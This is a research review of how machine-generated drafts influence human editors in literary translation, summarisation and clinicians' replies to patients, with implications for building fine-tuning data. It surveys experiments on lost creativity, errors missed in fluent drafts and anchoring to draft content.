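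Volkart and Bouillon averaged the scores for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in work from three organisations. Post-edits scored 7.8% below from-scratch translations at a Swiss sports organisation and at an insurance company. At the European Investment Bank, the difference was only 1.5% and not statistically significant. Raw DeepL output scored 22% lower for the bank's texts and 26% lower for the sports organisation's. The organisations had not kept the original drafts, so Volkart and Bouillon generated this output in 2024. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how much variety the post-editors added, but the difference is in the same direction as in Toral's figures.

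The results on syntax were less consistent for the professional texts. On two of three measures, post-edits at the sports organisation followed the English sentence structure more closely than from-scratch translations did. At the bank, post-editors reordered words more than from-scratch translators did.

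## Creativity in post-edited literary translation

Toral's statistics could not show whether an editor had translated a pun or an invented word well. A literal translation of these fails, so the translator has to come up with something else. Toral and Ana Guerberof-Arenas studied such passages in two experiments with fiction.

*The Impact of Post-editing and Machine Translation on Creativity and Reading Experience* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2020) compared three Catalan versions of a short English story about a murder. The version translated from scratch scored 68.77 for creativity, the post-edited version 58.52 and the raw machine output 11.43. But only one literary translator judged the texts, and the story depended more on action than on style.

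The second experiment in *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) used a harder text, Kurt Vonnegut's short story "2BR02B". Two professional literary translators worked into Catalan and two into Dutch. Each translated half of the story from scratch and post-edited a machine translation of the other half. The machine translations came from neural systems trained partly on novels. Five other literary translators, three for Catalan and two for Dutch, reviewed the from-scratch, post-edited and unedited machine versions without knowing which was which.

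### Scoring creativity

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral define a creative translation as one that is new and acceptable. To measure newness, two annotators marked places in the English text, such as metaphors, idioms, puns and invented words, where they expected a translator to need a new solution. They marked 185 places in total but agreed on only 77.

The reviewers then classified the translation of each place as a reproduction if it kept the original idea or image, even if it read well, and as a creative shift if it used a vaguer, more specific or different one. To measure acceptability, they gave 1 penalty point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 15 for a critical one, and awarded "kudos" for exceptionally good solutions.

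Creativity score = (creative shifts / marked places − (error points − kudos) / words in the source) × 100

For the Catalan from-scratch translation, this gives:

(82/185 − (31 − 5)/2,548) × 100 ≈ 43

The table shows the reviewers' average counts and the resulting scores.

| Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Kudos | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, from scratch | 82 | 31 | 5 | 43 |
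| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 3 | 33 |
| Catalan, machine output | 15 | 416 | 0 | −8 |
| Dutch, from scratch | 79 | 75 | 31 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 8 | 25 |
| Dutch, machine output | 26 | 528 | 1 | −7 |

In both languages, the post-edits had about a fifth fewer creative shifts than the from-scratch translations. The editors closed 75% of the gap between machine output and from-scratch translation in Catalan and 70% in Dutch, both within the range Toral found for vocabulary.

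The formula gives errors little weight. Losing one creative shift lowers the score by 0.54 points, almost as much as a critical error (0.59) and far more than a minor one (0.04). In Catalan, the missing shifts therefore account for about nine points of the ten-point gap between the post-edit and the from-scratch translation. But the post-edits also had more error points, twice as many in Catalan and three times as many in Dutch, so the ranking does not depend on the weights.

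One edited line contains both a creative shift and an error. A character asks, "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The Catalan draft translated the idiom word for word, as *Quin home de les meves sabates no estaria content?* ("What man of my shoes wouldn't be happy?"). The post-editor wrote *Qui estaria content al meu lloc?* ("Who would be happy in my place?"). All three reviewers counted the change from shoes to place as a creative shift. But the editor also dropped the *no*, which reversed a meaning the draft had got right.

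All three reviewers put the *no* back in their corrections, but only one recorded a major mistranslation. The others noted minor faults of punctuation, grammar and idiom. Agreement on individual errors was poor for five of the six texts, so the error counts are rough. But all three reviewers rated the from-scratch translations extremely good and the machine output extremely bad, with the post-edits in between.

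The drafts influenced the translators, even though the translators rewrote a great deal. The edit rate between the draft and the post-edited version was 0.55 in Catalan and 0.42 in Dutch, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for the translations made from scratch. The drafts did not reliably save time either. The Catalan translators were about 16% faster when post-editing, and the Dutch translators were about 16% slower.

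### The translators' accounts

The Stanford experiment showed that translators stay close to a draft, but not why. In interviews, one translator of the Vonnegut story compared the draft to a "corset", and others described how hard it was to get away from a wording that was already there. They had the same trouble with any translation they had read beforehand, because it stuck in their heads. This suggests that at least some post-editors stop thinking of alternatives, rather than thinking of them and deciding not to type them.

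An earlier group of six professional literary translators gave a similar account in *Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* (Toral, Oliver and Ribas-Bellestín, 2020). They worked faster when post-editing but preferred translating from scratch because they felt less constrained.

Such accounts are not always accurate. The Vonnegut translators felt that post-editing took more effort than translating from scratch, although they typed about half as much and paused less often when post-editing. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suggest that enjoyable work may feel easier. One translator expected readers to find the post-edited and from-scratch versions identical, but the reviewers were surprised to learn that the same people had produced both. If translators can misjudge how post-editing affects their work, developers should not rely on annotators to report how much a draft has influenced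 them.

### What readers noticed

Ordinary readers were less consistent than the reviewers. The 88 Catalans who read the murder story in the first experiment found the version translated from scratch slightly more engaging and the post-edited version slightly more enjoyable, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2023), in *To be or not to be*, then gave the Vonnegut story to 103 Catalan and 120 Dutch readers. Each read one version, chosen at random, and answered questions about how engaging and enjoyable the story was and how good the translation seemed. Some of the Dutch group read the English original instead. The researchers ranked the readers in each language by score, and the table gives the average ranks. Higher numbers are better, but only those in the same row are comparable.

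| Readers and measure | From scratch | Post-edited | Machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, engagement | 65.6 | 48.3 | 41.7 |
| Catalan, enjoyment | 62.6 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
| Catalan, translation | 62.6 | 51.6 | 41.5 |
| Dutch, engagement | 58.3 | 65.6 | 45.5 |
| Dutch, enjoyment | 58.6 | 64.5 | 48.0 |
| Dutch, translation | 51.4 | 55.5 | 29.8 |

Catalan readers were significantly more engaged by the from-scratch translation than by the post-edit. Their opinions of the two as translations did not differ significantly, and the paper gives conflicting results for enjoyment. Dutch readers gave the post-edit slightly higher scores on all three measures, but none of the differences was significant.

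The Dutch result is odd, because reviewers had found three times as many error points in that post-edit. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suggest that Dutch readers are used to reading English-language authors in the original and may prefer a translation that stays close to the English, but they have not tested this. Readers may also have missed some of the errors, since almost half of the error points were for accuracy and a mistranslation is easy to miss without seeing the original.

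Readers can fail to notice a lost pun for the same reason, though they may enjoy one that survives. In the story, "2BR02B" is a telephone number, with the zero pronounced "naught". The Catalan version translated from scratch changed it to "CONOC". The Catalan letter C sounds like *ser*, "to be", so the number reads as *ser o no ser*. One reader named this as a favourite part.

### How far the results generalise

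Two stories and a few translators are a small basis for a general claim about creativity. The 185 marked places in the Vonnegut experiment add little to that basis, because the same two people translated all of them in each language. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral warn that individual ability could have affected the results. Both Dutch translators were new to post-editing, and they may have kept too much of the draft because they thought they were supposed to.

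Translation from scratch did better than post-editing in all three comparisons, counting the first experiment. If the method made no difference, that would still happen by chance one time in eight. The case is stronger with four studies by other researchers, which Guerberof-Arenas and Toral cite. In these studies, of translation into Turkish, German and Slovene, post-editing made texts less creative or weakened the translator's voice. It is reasonable to conclude that drafts often constrain literary translators, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

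### Drafts from language models

The drafts in these experiments were poor by current standards. Castaldo and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 saved a lot of time on the Atwood novel, also counted creative shifts using the same method. The from-scratch Italian translation had shifts at 30% of the marked places, while post-edits of GPT-3.5's drafts had them at 24%, again a fifth fewer. With better drafts, the gap closed. Post-edits had shifts at 30% of the places when the drafts came from a small Mistral model fine-tuned on literature, and at 32% when they came from GPT-4.

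To get a creativity score, Castaldo and colleagues multiplied these shares by COMET, the automatic quality metric. The from-scratch translation scored 25.5%, and the post-edits scored 20.1% (GPT-3.5), 24.9% (Mistral) and 26.5% (GPT-4). These scores are not comparable with those for the Vonnegut story, and they add little to the count of shifts because COMET varied only between 0.83 and 0.85.

Automatic metrics are a poor substitute for human reviewers of literary translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 keen readers compare published English translations of recent novels with versions that language-model agents had produced and revised. Readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages, yet the machine versions scored higher on every automatic metric. The study included no human post-edits,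 so it cannot show whether an editor would have closed the gap.

Post-edited translations and those made from scratch may now differ less in creative shifts, but Gerrits and colleagues still usually found more errors in post-edits of GPT-4o drafts. The Atwood experiment is no larger than the Vonnegut one, though, with four translators and one excerpt.

A count of shifts in the finished text also does not show whether the editor or the model introduced them. Language models translate less literally than older systems, so some of the shifts in the GPT-4 post-edits may already have been in the drafts. In other cases, a bad draft forced the editor to invent something. Atwood calls her fictional cities "the pleeblands", which the Mistral draft translated as *le plebe*, roughly "the plebs". The post-editor replaced this with *terre di plebelandia*, "lands of Plebland", but might have kept a more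 plausible translation.

*Metaphors in Literary Post-Editing* (Dorst, Nas and Zeven, 2026) reports that post-editors changed only about one in three metaphors in drafts from neural systems and language models. The editors found it hard to judge which of the machine's solutions were acceptable. An unchanged metaphor may be a good one, so this figure does not measure lost creativity.

Editing can restore some features of style. In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026) went back to the Atwood texts and counted words associated with emotions. The human translation had 738. Editing raised the count from 636 to 731 for Mistral, from 717 to 728 for GPT-4 and from 718 to 745 for GPT-3.5. The totals do not show whether those words were in the right places.

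### Tasks with many good answers

Literary translation matters for fine-tuning because a literary text has more acceptable translations than most texts do. Suppose a sentence has two good translations, and translators working from scratch would use each about half the time. If they all accept a draft containing the first, the second never appears in their work. A request for a bedtime story has a vast number of good answers, and an editor who accepts the draft's plot and characters rules out nearly all of them, even if the edited story is excellent.

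There is some evidence that training on a range of good answers is useful. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a paper on translating memes, cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which literary translation systems trained on several varied translations of a text mostly outperformed those trained on one.

The evidence that drafts do more harm in more open tasks is weaker. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral conclude that more creativity is lost when the source text is more creative. In Catalan, however, the gap between post-editing and from-scratch translation was about ten points for both stories. That gap was 24% of the score for the Vonnegut story and 15% for the other, but Guerberof-Arenas and Toral had also changed the method between experiments.

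Their measure does not transfer directly to chatbot responses either, because a response has no source text to depart from. A closer test would have several people answer the same prompt, with and without a draft, and compare how much their answers differ. It could also include a condition that Guerberof-Arenas and Toral did not try, in which people see the machine's version only after writing their own first draft.

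## Fluent drafts and missed errors: a 2026 classroom experiment

A draft can also lead an editor to overlook mistakes. Scourneau and De Faria Pires looked for this effect in their experiment with GPT-5.0's two French translations of a newspaper editorial. They randomly assigned the plain draft to six of the 12 students and the more varied one to the other six. The prompt for the varied draft also asked for natural French and no calques, which are phrases translated word for word from another language.

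The varied draft was more idiomatic. Where the editorial called for a paradigm shift, the plain draft had *Un changement de paradigme est nécessaire*, which follows the English exactly, while the varied draft had *Un véritable changement de cap s'impose* ("A real change of course is essential"). The students had a lot of training in translation but little in post-editing, and the researchers did not tell them where the drafts came from.

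### What survived editing

Every text edited from the varied draft had a higher type-token ratio (0.527 to 0.537) than every text edited from the plain one (0.493 to 0.512), so the difference in vocabulary that remained after editing was not due to one or two students.

The result for sentence structure is less clear, and the difference between the drafts may have shrunk rather than disappeared. On one of the four measures, which compares whole grammatical structures, the students narrowed the gap from 0.057 to 0.015. But on the measure of reordering, the gap only fell from 0.027 to 0.021. Individual students' reordering scores varied so much that a test with six texts per group could easily miss a difference of that size.

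### How the annotators classified the edits

The researchers sorted the edits with a marking system for teachers, which Bodart, Piette and Lefer describe in *The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)*. Two experienced translators marked the errors in each draft and agreed on a single list. They found 31 errors in the plain draft and 24 in the varied one, though they sometimes considered the varied draft's errors more serious. Each annotator then compared the students' texts with the drafts and applied seven labels.

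| Label | Error in the draft? | What the student did |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | Yes | Corrected it |
| Incomplete | Yes | Made a justified change that did not go far enough |
| Unsuccessful | Yes | Replaced it with another error |
| Missing | Yes | Left it alone |
| Value-adding | No | Improved the text |
| Unnecessary | No | Made it neither better nor worse |
| Error-introducing | No | Made it wrong |

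The missed error rate is the number of missing edits divided by the number of errors in the draft. It excludes errors that a student noticed but failed to fix.

### A higher rate of missed errors

Students missed 49.2% of the errors in the plain draft and 70.8% of those in the varied one. They successfully corrected 30.6% in the plain draft and 15.2% in the varied one. The last figure should be 15.6%, because the paper miscalculates one student's rate. The table converts the rates into averages per text, using both annotators' counts.

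| Average per text | Plain draft | Varied draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 31 | 24 |
| Left alone | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Corrected | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Changed but still wrong | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| New errors introduced | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| All faults in the finished text | 27.3 | 22.3 |

The three outcomes for the draft's errors do not add up exactly to 31 and 24, because the annotators gave some errors more than one label and others none.

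The students working from the varied draft left almost two more errors untouched, although their draft contained seven fewer. But their finished texts had about five fewer faults in total, because they spoiled less correct text and made fewer failed corrections. By these counts, the varied draft led to a better translation, but the counts weight every fault equally, so a few serious mistranslations could reverse that judgement.

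### Was fluency the cause?

One error shows how natural phrasing can hide a change of meaning. The editorial mentioned a war that had "horrified European populations". The plain draft translated this literally, as *a horrifié les populations européennes*. The varied draft had *a profondément choqué les opinions publiques* ("deeply shocked public opinion"), which leaves out "European". Three of the six students did not put it back. The French sentence is complete without the word, so an editor has to compare it with the English to notice the omission.

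Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the students trusted the varied draft too much because it was fluent, and that they became less vigilant because it gave them less to do. The remaining errors may also have been harder to see, regardless of the students' trust or vigilance.

The omission of "European" illustrates the problem. It occurred only in the varied draft, so nobody knows how many of the other six students would have caught it. The two missed error rates describe different sets of errors, and a rate can rise without any change in the editor. Suppose an editor catches nine in ten obvious errors and two in ten subtle ones:

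- In a draft with 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, the editor catches 13 of 30 and misses 57%.
- In a draft with only the 20 subtle errors, the editor catches 4 and misses 80%.

The edits give some support to this explanation. Students working from the varied draft changed far fewer of its errors, an average of 5.8 per text compared with 16.0 for the plain draft. Their edits to the rest of the text fell much less, from 19.8 to 15.7. A general loss of vigilance should have reduced both kinds of edit by similar proportions. This is only a hint, though, because a more idiomatic draft also needs fewer improvements where it is correct.

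Chance differences between the students are a less likely explanation. Scourneau and De Faria Pires did not test the error rates for significance, but a rank test on the individual students' rates gives p ≈ 0.04 both for missed errors and for successful corrections. That test cannot show whether the result holds for other texts, because the experiment used only one. A stronger design would be to plant the same errors in a plain draft and a fluent one, then compare how often people find them in each.

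### Other students

Yamada found a similar pattern in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, which compared two generations of Google Translate. In a 2014 experiment, 43 students in Japan post-edited a statistical system's Japanese translation of a Wikipedia passage about Steve Jobs. Yamada later gave 28 similar students a neural system's translation of the same passage.

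The statistical draft contained 31 major errors and the neural draft 10. Students corrected 77.7% of the major errors in the statistical draft and 68% in the neural draft, but the finished neural text still had fewer, an average of 3.2 compared with 6.9. The evidence that students corrected neural errors at a lower rate is weak, because Yamada concludes that the difference was not significant and the two groups took part three years apart.

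Yamada's explanation is that neural systems make the same kinds of errors as student translators, so students have trouble correcting them. In one source sentence, Gil Amelio, then head of Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer" after Apple's own operating system project failed. The machine draft, in natural Japanese, had Amelio moving to NeXT, and most students did not correct it. That sentence accounted for 38% of the errors that remained after editing. The students were majoring in English, not translation, and Yamada thinks many did not know what "turned to" meant here, in which case reading more carefully would not have helped them.

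In *Source or Target First?*, Volkart, Girletti and colleagues tested whether students would find more errors if they read the source text first. Twenty master's students in Geneva edited DeepL's French or Italian translation of an English news article. For half of the article, students saw each English sentence first and had to click to see its translation. For the other half, they saw the translation first.

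When the translation came first, students spent an average of 57.8 seconds on each segment before displaying the English, and some finished editing before they looked at it. When the English came first, they moved on to the translation after 4.2 seconds. They corrected almost the same share of errors either way, 50.5% with the English first and 50.0% with the translation first. Seeing the English first led them to make slightly more optional changes, which suggests that it made them rely less on the draft's wording but didn't help them find mistakes.

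The 50% figure is close to the result for GPT-5.0's plain draft. The agreement is only rough evidence, because in the Geneva study one teacher per language decided what counted as an error, and a stricter teacher would have found more errors that the students could miss.

### Professional translators

Experienced people miss errors too, including doctors who edit drafts of messages to patients. For translators, Yamada uses an 85% correction rate as the professional standard. The figure comes from *Using error annotation to evaluate machine translation and human post-editing* (Comparin and Mendes, 2017), a study of customer service emails and web pages. An online community of translators edited Google's Italian drafts for Unbabel, a translation company, and errors fell from 1,104 to 170.

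The total number of errors fell by 85%, but this is not exactly the share of original errors that editors corrected. The annotation tool allowed only one error per expression, so correcting a serious error could bring a lesser one into the count. Errors of fluency, such as wrong articles or word order, fell by 90.2%, while errors of accuracy fell by 76.7%. Editors therefore seem to find a mistake more easily when it makes the sentence read badly.

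Planted errors give a more direct test because researchers know exactly what the editors should find. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 professionals for a study of translation from English into Italian and Dutch. For the main task, 24 of them edited drafts of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. The researchers had added 13 critical errors to the drafts, such as a missing negation or two swapped numbers.

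Six of the 24 worked without any help in finding errors, and on average they edited only 44% of the planted ones. Three dealt with the missing negation and one dealt with the swapped numbers. All six left the same three of the four corrupted acronyms unchanged. A smaller study, *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), found that professionals fixed 62.5% of planted errors in ordinary post-editing into Dutch. Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than a system's own, so these figures are not directly comparable with the students' rates, but they do show that professionals often miss important errors.

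When an editor misses an error in fine-tuning data, the error appears in both the draft and the edited response, so SFT trains the model to repeat it and preference training does little to discourage it.

### Marking likely errors

Software can try to direct editors' attention by highlighting words that are likely to be wrong. Sarti and colleagues compared ordinary post-editing with three kinds of highlight. The first marked words that at least two of three professionals had changed in earlier edits, as a best case for what software might achieve. The second came from XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had annotated. The third marked words for which the translation system had high uncertainty. Three translators in each language worked under each condition.

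Translators edited 60% to 63% of the planted errors with highlights and 44% without them. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 errors in both languages, yet the translators using it edited only 60%. Some of the improvement may reflect differences between the groups. Translators whose highlights were based on earlier edits changed one corrupted acronym 58% of the time even though it wasn't highlighted, while nobody in the group without highlights changed it.

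The researchers also had other translators count all the errors in a sample of 148 segments. The table gives the totals, averaged over the three editors in each group.

| Version | Errors in Italian | Errors in Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 150 | 134 |
| Edited without highlights | 98 | 101 |
| Highlights from earlier edits | 44 | 120 |
| XCOMET highlights | 99 | 134 |
| Uncertainty highlights | 119 | 84 |

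No kind of highlight helped in both languages. With the best-case highlights, the Italian editors left less than half as many errors as with ordinary post-editing, but the Dutch editors left more. Each group had only three people, so one careless or unusually thorough editor could account for much of the difference.

Highlights did not make editing consistently faster either. Two-thirds of the translators who used them were slower on biomedical texts than when they later worked without highlights, and two-thirds were faster on social media posts. The Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much of the text as colleagues without them, while the Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less.

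Van Tellingen and colleagues reduced the effect of individual differences by having the same eight professional translators work under every condition. Each translator edited eight texts of about 200 words, two in each of four ways: with no help, with XCOMET highlights, with highlights based on a language model's corrections, and with those corrections as suggestions the translator could click to accept. Each text contained two planted errors, so the eight translators together had 32 chances to fix one under each condition.

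They fixed 62.5% without help, 90.6% with either kind of highlight and 84.4% with suggestions. In other words, highlights raised the number fixed from 20 to 29. But the software had not found all of these errors. XCOMET had marked 11 of the 16 and the language model 10, and the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. If translators had fixed unmarked errors at the same rate as in ordinary post-editing, XCOMET alone would have achieved about 82%:

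(11 × 0.906 + 5 × 0.625) / 16 ≈ 0.82

The true figure could be lower if highlights draw attention away from the words they leave unmarked.

Despite the improvement on planted errors, van Tellingen and colleagues found no significant gain in speed or overall quality from highlights or suggestions. These results are compatible because one experienced translator scored the texts sentence by sentence, and correcting one more critical error has little effect on an average over many sentences, even though an error such as a missing "not" in medical advice can matter greatly to a reader. The study was also small enough to miss a modest improvement in quality.

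The translators' impressions did not match these results. Five of the eight said the highlights made no difference to their ability to spot errors, and some found them distracting. They preferred the suggestions. Six thought the suggestions had made them faster, and seven thought the suggestions had improved the translation.

The translators accepted about half of the suggestions, each time replacing one piece of machine wording with another. This is a drawback for anyone who wants human wording in the finished text. Highlights avoid it because the editor has to write any replacement.

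## Summaries and patient messages edited from model drafts

Some of the effects in translation could depend on working between two languages. A French draft can keep the word order of its English source, and the editor may not change it. If drafts also influence people who read and write in only one language, the problem extends beyond translation.

Summaries are a useful first test because the writer has a source text, as a translator does, but has to choose what to include. Someone replying to a patient has even more to decide, which makes the reply a closer match for a chatbot response.

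### Summaries of news and Reddit posts

Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, recruited 72 English speakers with expertise in writing, journalism or communication. Half summarised British news articles and half summarised Reddit posts about embarrassing mistakes. Within each half, 12 people wrote summaries by hand, 12 edited drafts from the summarisation model Pegasus, and 12 edited human-written drafts. The human-written drafts were the opening sentences of the news articles and the Reddit posters' own "TL;DR" lines. Each participant wrote or edited ten summaries, and the editors did not know whether a person or a machine had written their drafts.

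Paid raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7. For Reddit posts, summaries written from scratch were better overall than those edited from model drafts (p = 0.03) or human drafts (p < 0.01). For news, summaries written from scratch again had the highest average, but the differences in overall quality were not significant (p = 0.08). However, news summaries edited from model drafts covered less of the main information than those written from scratch (p = 0.01), and those edited from human drafts were less accurate (p = 0.03).

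The loss of accuracy may have come from drafts that contained facts missing from the text. Participants saw the news articles without their opening sentences, so human drafts could include such facts, and model drafts could too. Raters marked down any summary that added facts. In one example, both the Pegasus draft and the edited version say that Barcelona signed the footballer Paulinho "for an undisclosed fee". The article didn't mention the fee, and another summary of it gives a figure of 40 million euros.

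Drafts did not reliably save time either. Editing a model's draft summaries of news was faster on average than writing by hand, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Editing the human-written TL;DR lines of Reddit posts was slower (p = 0.03), probably because many of them were poor. Drafts seem to have been most useful to people who didn't know the subject. Half of those summarising British news mentioned a lack of background knowledge, about cricket for instance, compared with 8% of those summarising Reddit posts.

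One participant, who was editing human-written drafts, admitted deferring to them and would "edit a few things, but not add anything major". Another wrote a summary before looking at the draft. The experiments on literary translation did not include this condition, and Lai and colleagues did not test it separately.

The p-values make these differences look more certain than they are. They are consistent with a test that treated the 360 summaries of each kind of text as independent, although only 36 people wrote them. Pegasus is also an old model, and a current one would write better drafts.

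### Replies with no source text

Someone editing a translation or summary can check a suspected mistake against the source. A doctor can check a draft reply against the patient's message and medical record, but neither contains the answer. The doctor has to decide what is probably wrong with the patient, what the patient should do and how much to explain. Someone editing a chatbot's advice is in much the same position.

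Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how open-ended such replies are. They collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages and used a language model to match the content sentence by sentence. If one clinician's reply served as another's draft, it would save only about 24% of the editing. This figure combines the share of the draft that the second clinician could keep with the share of the second clinician's reply that the draft already covered. Clinicians working alone say different things, so if they agree much more after editing the same draft, the draft is probably the reason.

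In a 2023 experiment at a Boston hospital, six radiation oncologists answered simulated messages from cancer patients, first by hand and then by editing GPT-4's drafts until they were clinically acceptable (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of using a large language model*). Each doctor worked on 26 cases in both stages. Two other doctors helped classify the content of the replies.

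Handwritten replies averaged 34 words, drafts 169 and edited replies 160. Editing had closed only about 7% of the gap in length:

(169 − 160) / (169 − 34) ≈ 0.07

Toral's post-editors had closed a much larger share of the gap in vocabulary.

The content of the edited replies also stayed close to the drafts. Across ten categories, such as self-care advice, the edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts (p = 0.81) but did differ from the handwritten replies (p < 0.0001). GPT-4's drafts had more education, self-care advice and backup plans than the doctors' handwritten replies. They less often included an instruction to come in for an examination or a statement of what the doctor would do next.

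Agreement between doctors rose too. Chen and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.10 for replies doctors wrote themselves and 0.52 for replies they edited from model drafts.

A busy doctor may only have time to type 34 words, and the longer reply may be what the doctor would have liked to send. The instructions also asked only for an acceptable reply, so doctors had no reason to delete sound advice. This is a good explanation for the extra education, but it hardly explains why doctors told patients to come in more often when they wrote by hand, since that instruction takes few words.

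In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors saw a risk of severe harm if the patient received the draft unedited, and in one they saw a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. These ratings do not measure how safe the edited replies were. In 77% of assessments, the doctors felt that the draft had made them more efficient.

### Accepting, cutting and adding

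All the oncologists wrote from scratch first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) randomised the order. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question received one answer written from scratch, one edited from a GPT-4o draft, and one that the doctor could revise only by telling the model what to change.

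Handwritten answers averaged 90 characters and directly edited ones 335. The doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts in the direct-editing condition, usually to shorten them. Across all 144 answers, editing closed about 8% of the gap in length between the drafts and the handwritten answers, almost the same share as in Boston.

One doctor, explaining why so much of the draft text stayed, described leaving in advice that patients could wash their hair in the bath after one week. The doctor would have said two weeks, but left the advice unchanged because "it's not completely wrong". Unlike the literary translators who struggled to get away from a draft's wording, this doctor had different medical advice in mind and chose not to type it.

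When doctors did edit directly, they made 39 deletions and 14 additions. An editor who mostly cuts can remove a draft's excess but won't add what is missing. Seegmiller and colleagues found that drafts from three small language models with minimal instructions had much more of some things than clinicians' replies did, and much less of others.

| Content | Share of clinicians' replies | Share of model drafts |
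|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% |

Nobody edited these drafts, so we can only predict that editors would not add the missing questions. If that prediction is right, SFT on the edited replies would train a model to offer an assessment where a clinician would first have asked for more information.

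The drafts nevertheless seem to have improved the eye surgeons' answers. Other doctors from the group, who didn't know how the answers had been written, rated the edited ones as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the handwritten ones. Some of the handwritten answers were very thin. When asked whether a patient could take blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery, one doctor wrote only that the patient should follow the doctor's instructions. The surgeons were unpaid. People paid by a developer to write model responses would presumably write more than a sentence, so drafts might help them less.

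Direct editing took an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds for writing by hand. But the answers that doctors changed took 50 seconds, so almost all of the saving came from accepting drafts unchanged. Changes to content can be particularly slow. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, although frequent scheduling edits took more time in total.

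The eye surgeons told the model what to change in 35% of drafts, a method similar to the feedback option that Meta gave annotators for Llama 3. Raters judged the resulting answers less harmful than directly edited ones. The method was slow, at 85 seconds per changed answer, and in five cases the model made a different change from the one the surgeon wanted.

### Errors that doctors sent

Doctors also miss plain mistakes, as translators do. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

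- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, including seven to nine who sent the draft unedited and at least four who edited it but left the error in. Requiring annotators to make some edit would therefore not guarantee that they had checked the answer.

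Most of the doctors were happy with the drafts. Nineteen called them helpful, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the drafts caused the misses. The misspelt name existed only in the draft, but a doctor working alone might also have overlooked the clot or given outdated vaccine advice. The experiment would have needed an unaided group, like the one in the Stanford experiment, to measure that.

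### Drafts in real inboxes

Doctors rely on drafts less when they are writing to real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that drafts were little used in hospital pilot programs and that nearly all of them needed editing before being sent. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers more than 55,000 patient messages and reports that clinicians with access to drafts used them about 20% of the time.

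*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies in primary care. Doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. In the examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest. This is the best evidence against the idea that doctors simply adopt a draft's content.

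This is probably partly because these doctors were responsible for the patient and often knew the case. They could also ignore a draft. A doctor who uses one draft in five is likely to pick those that already say roughly the right thing and so need less correction. An annotator who must edit every draft, for a user who may not exist, is more like the doctors in the simulations. Developers could narrow the difference by letting annotators discard a draft and start again without losing pay.

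A model's help does not always noticeably change what doctors write. In a randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose consultations had chatbot support from those of doctors without it. However, these doctors were not editing a model's draft.

### Opinions and personal style

A model draft may improve a doctor's answer by including something the doctor forgot, but a writer is the only authority on their own opinion. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their own view. The writers made far fewer and smaller edits than expected, so the researchers dropped their planned measure of edit distance from the main analysis and recorded only whether a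 writer had changed anything. Some paragraphs may have needed no changes, since the model had received input from the writer. Others may have been close enough that the writer let them pass.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) found that participants who accepted an AI suggestion often adapted it to their own voice and experience but kept its central framing. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people, then added their own explanation of how and why it did so. The suggestion had determined the subject of that explanation. A measure such as edit rate would count the added words but would not capture this influence.

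Disliking a draft does not seem to reduce its influence much. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants were almost always dissatisfied with the first AI draft, yet most kept working on it or asked for another, and their finished texts stayed substantially anchored to AI-generated content. They still saw themselves as the authors and the AI as a tool.

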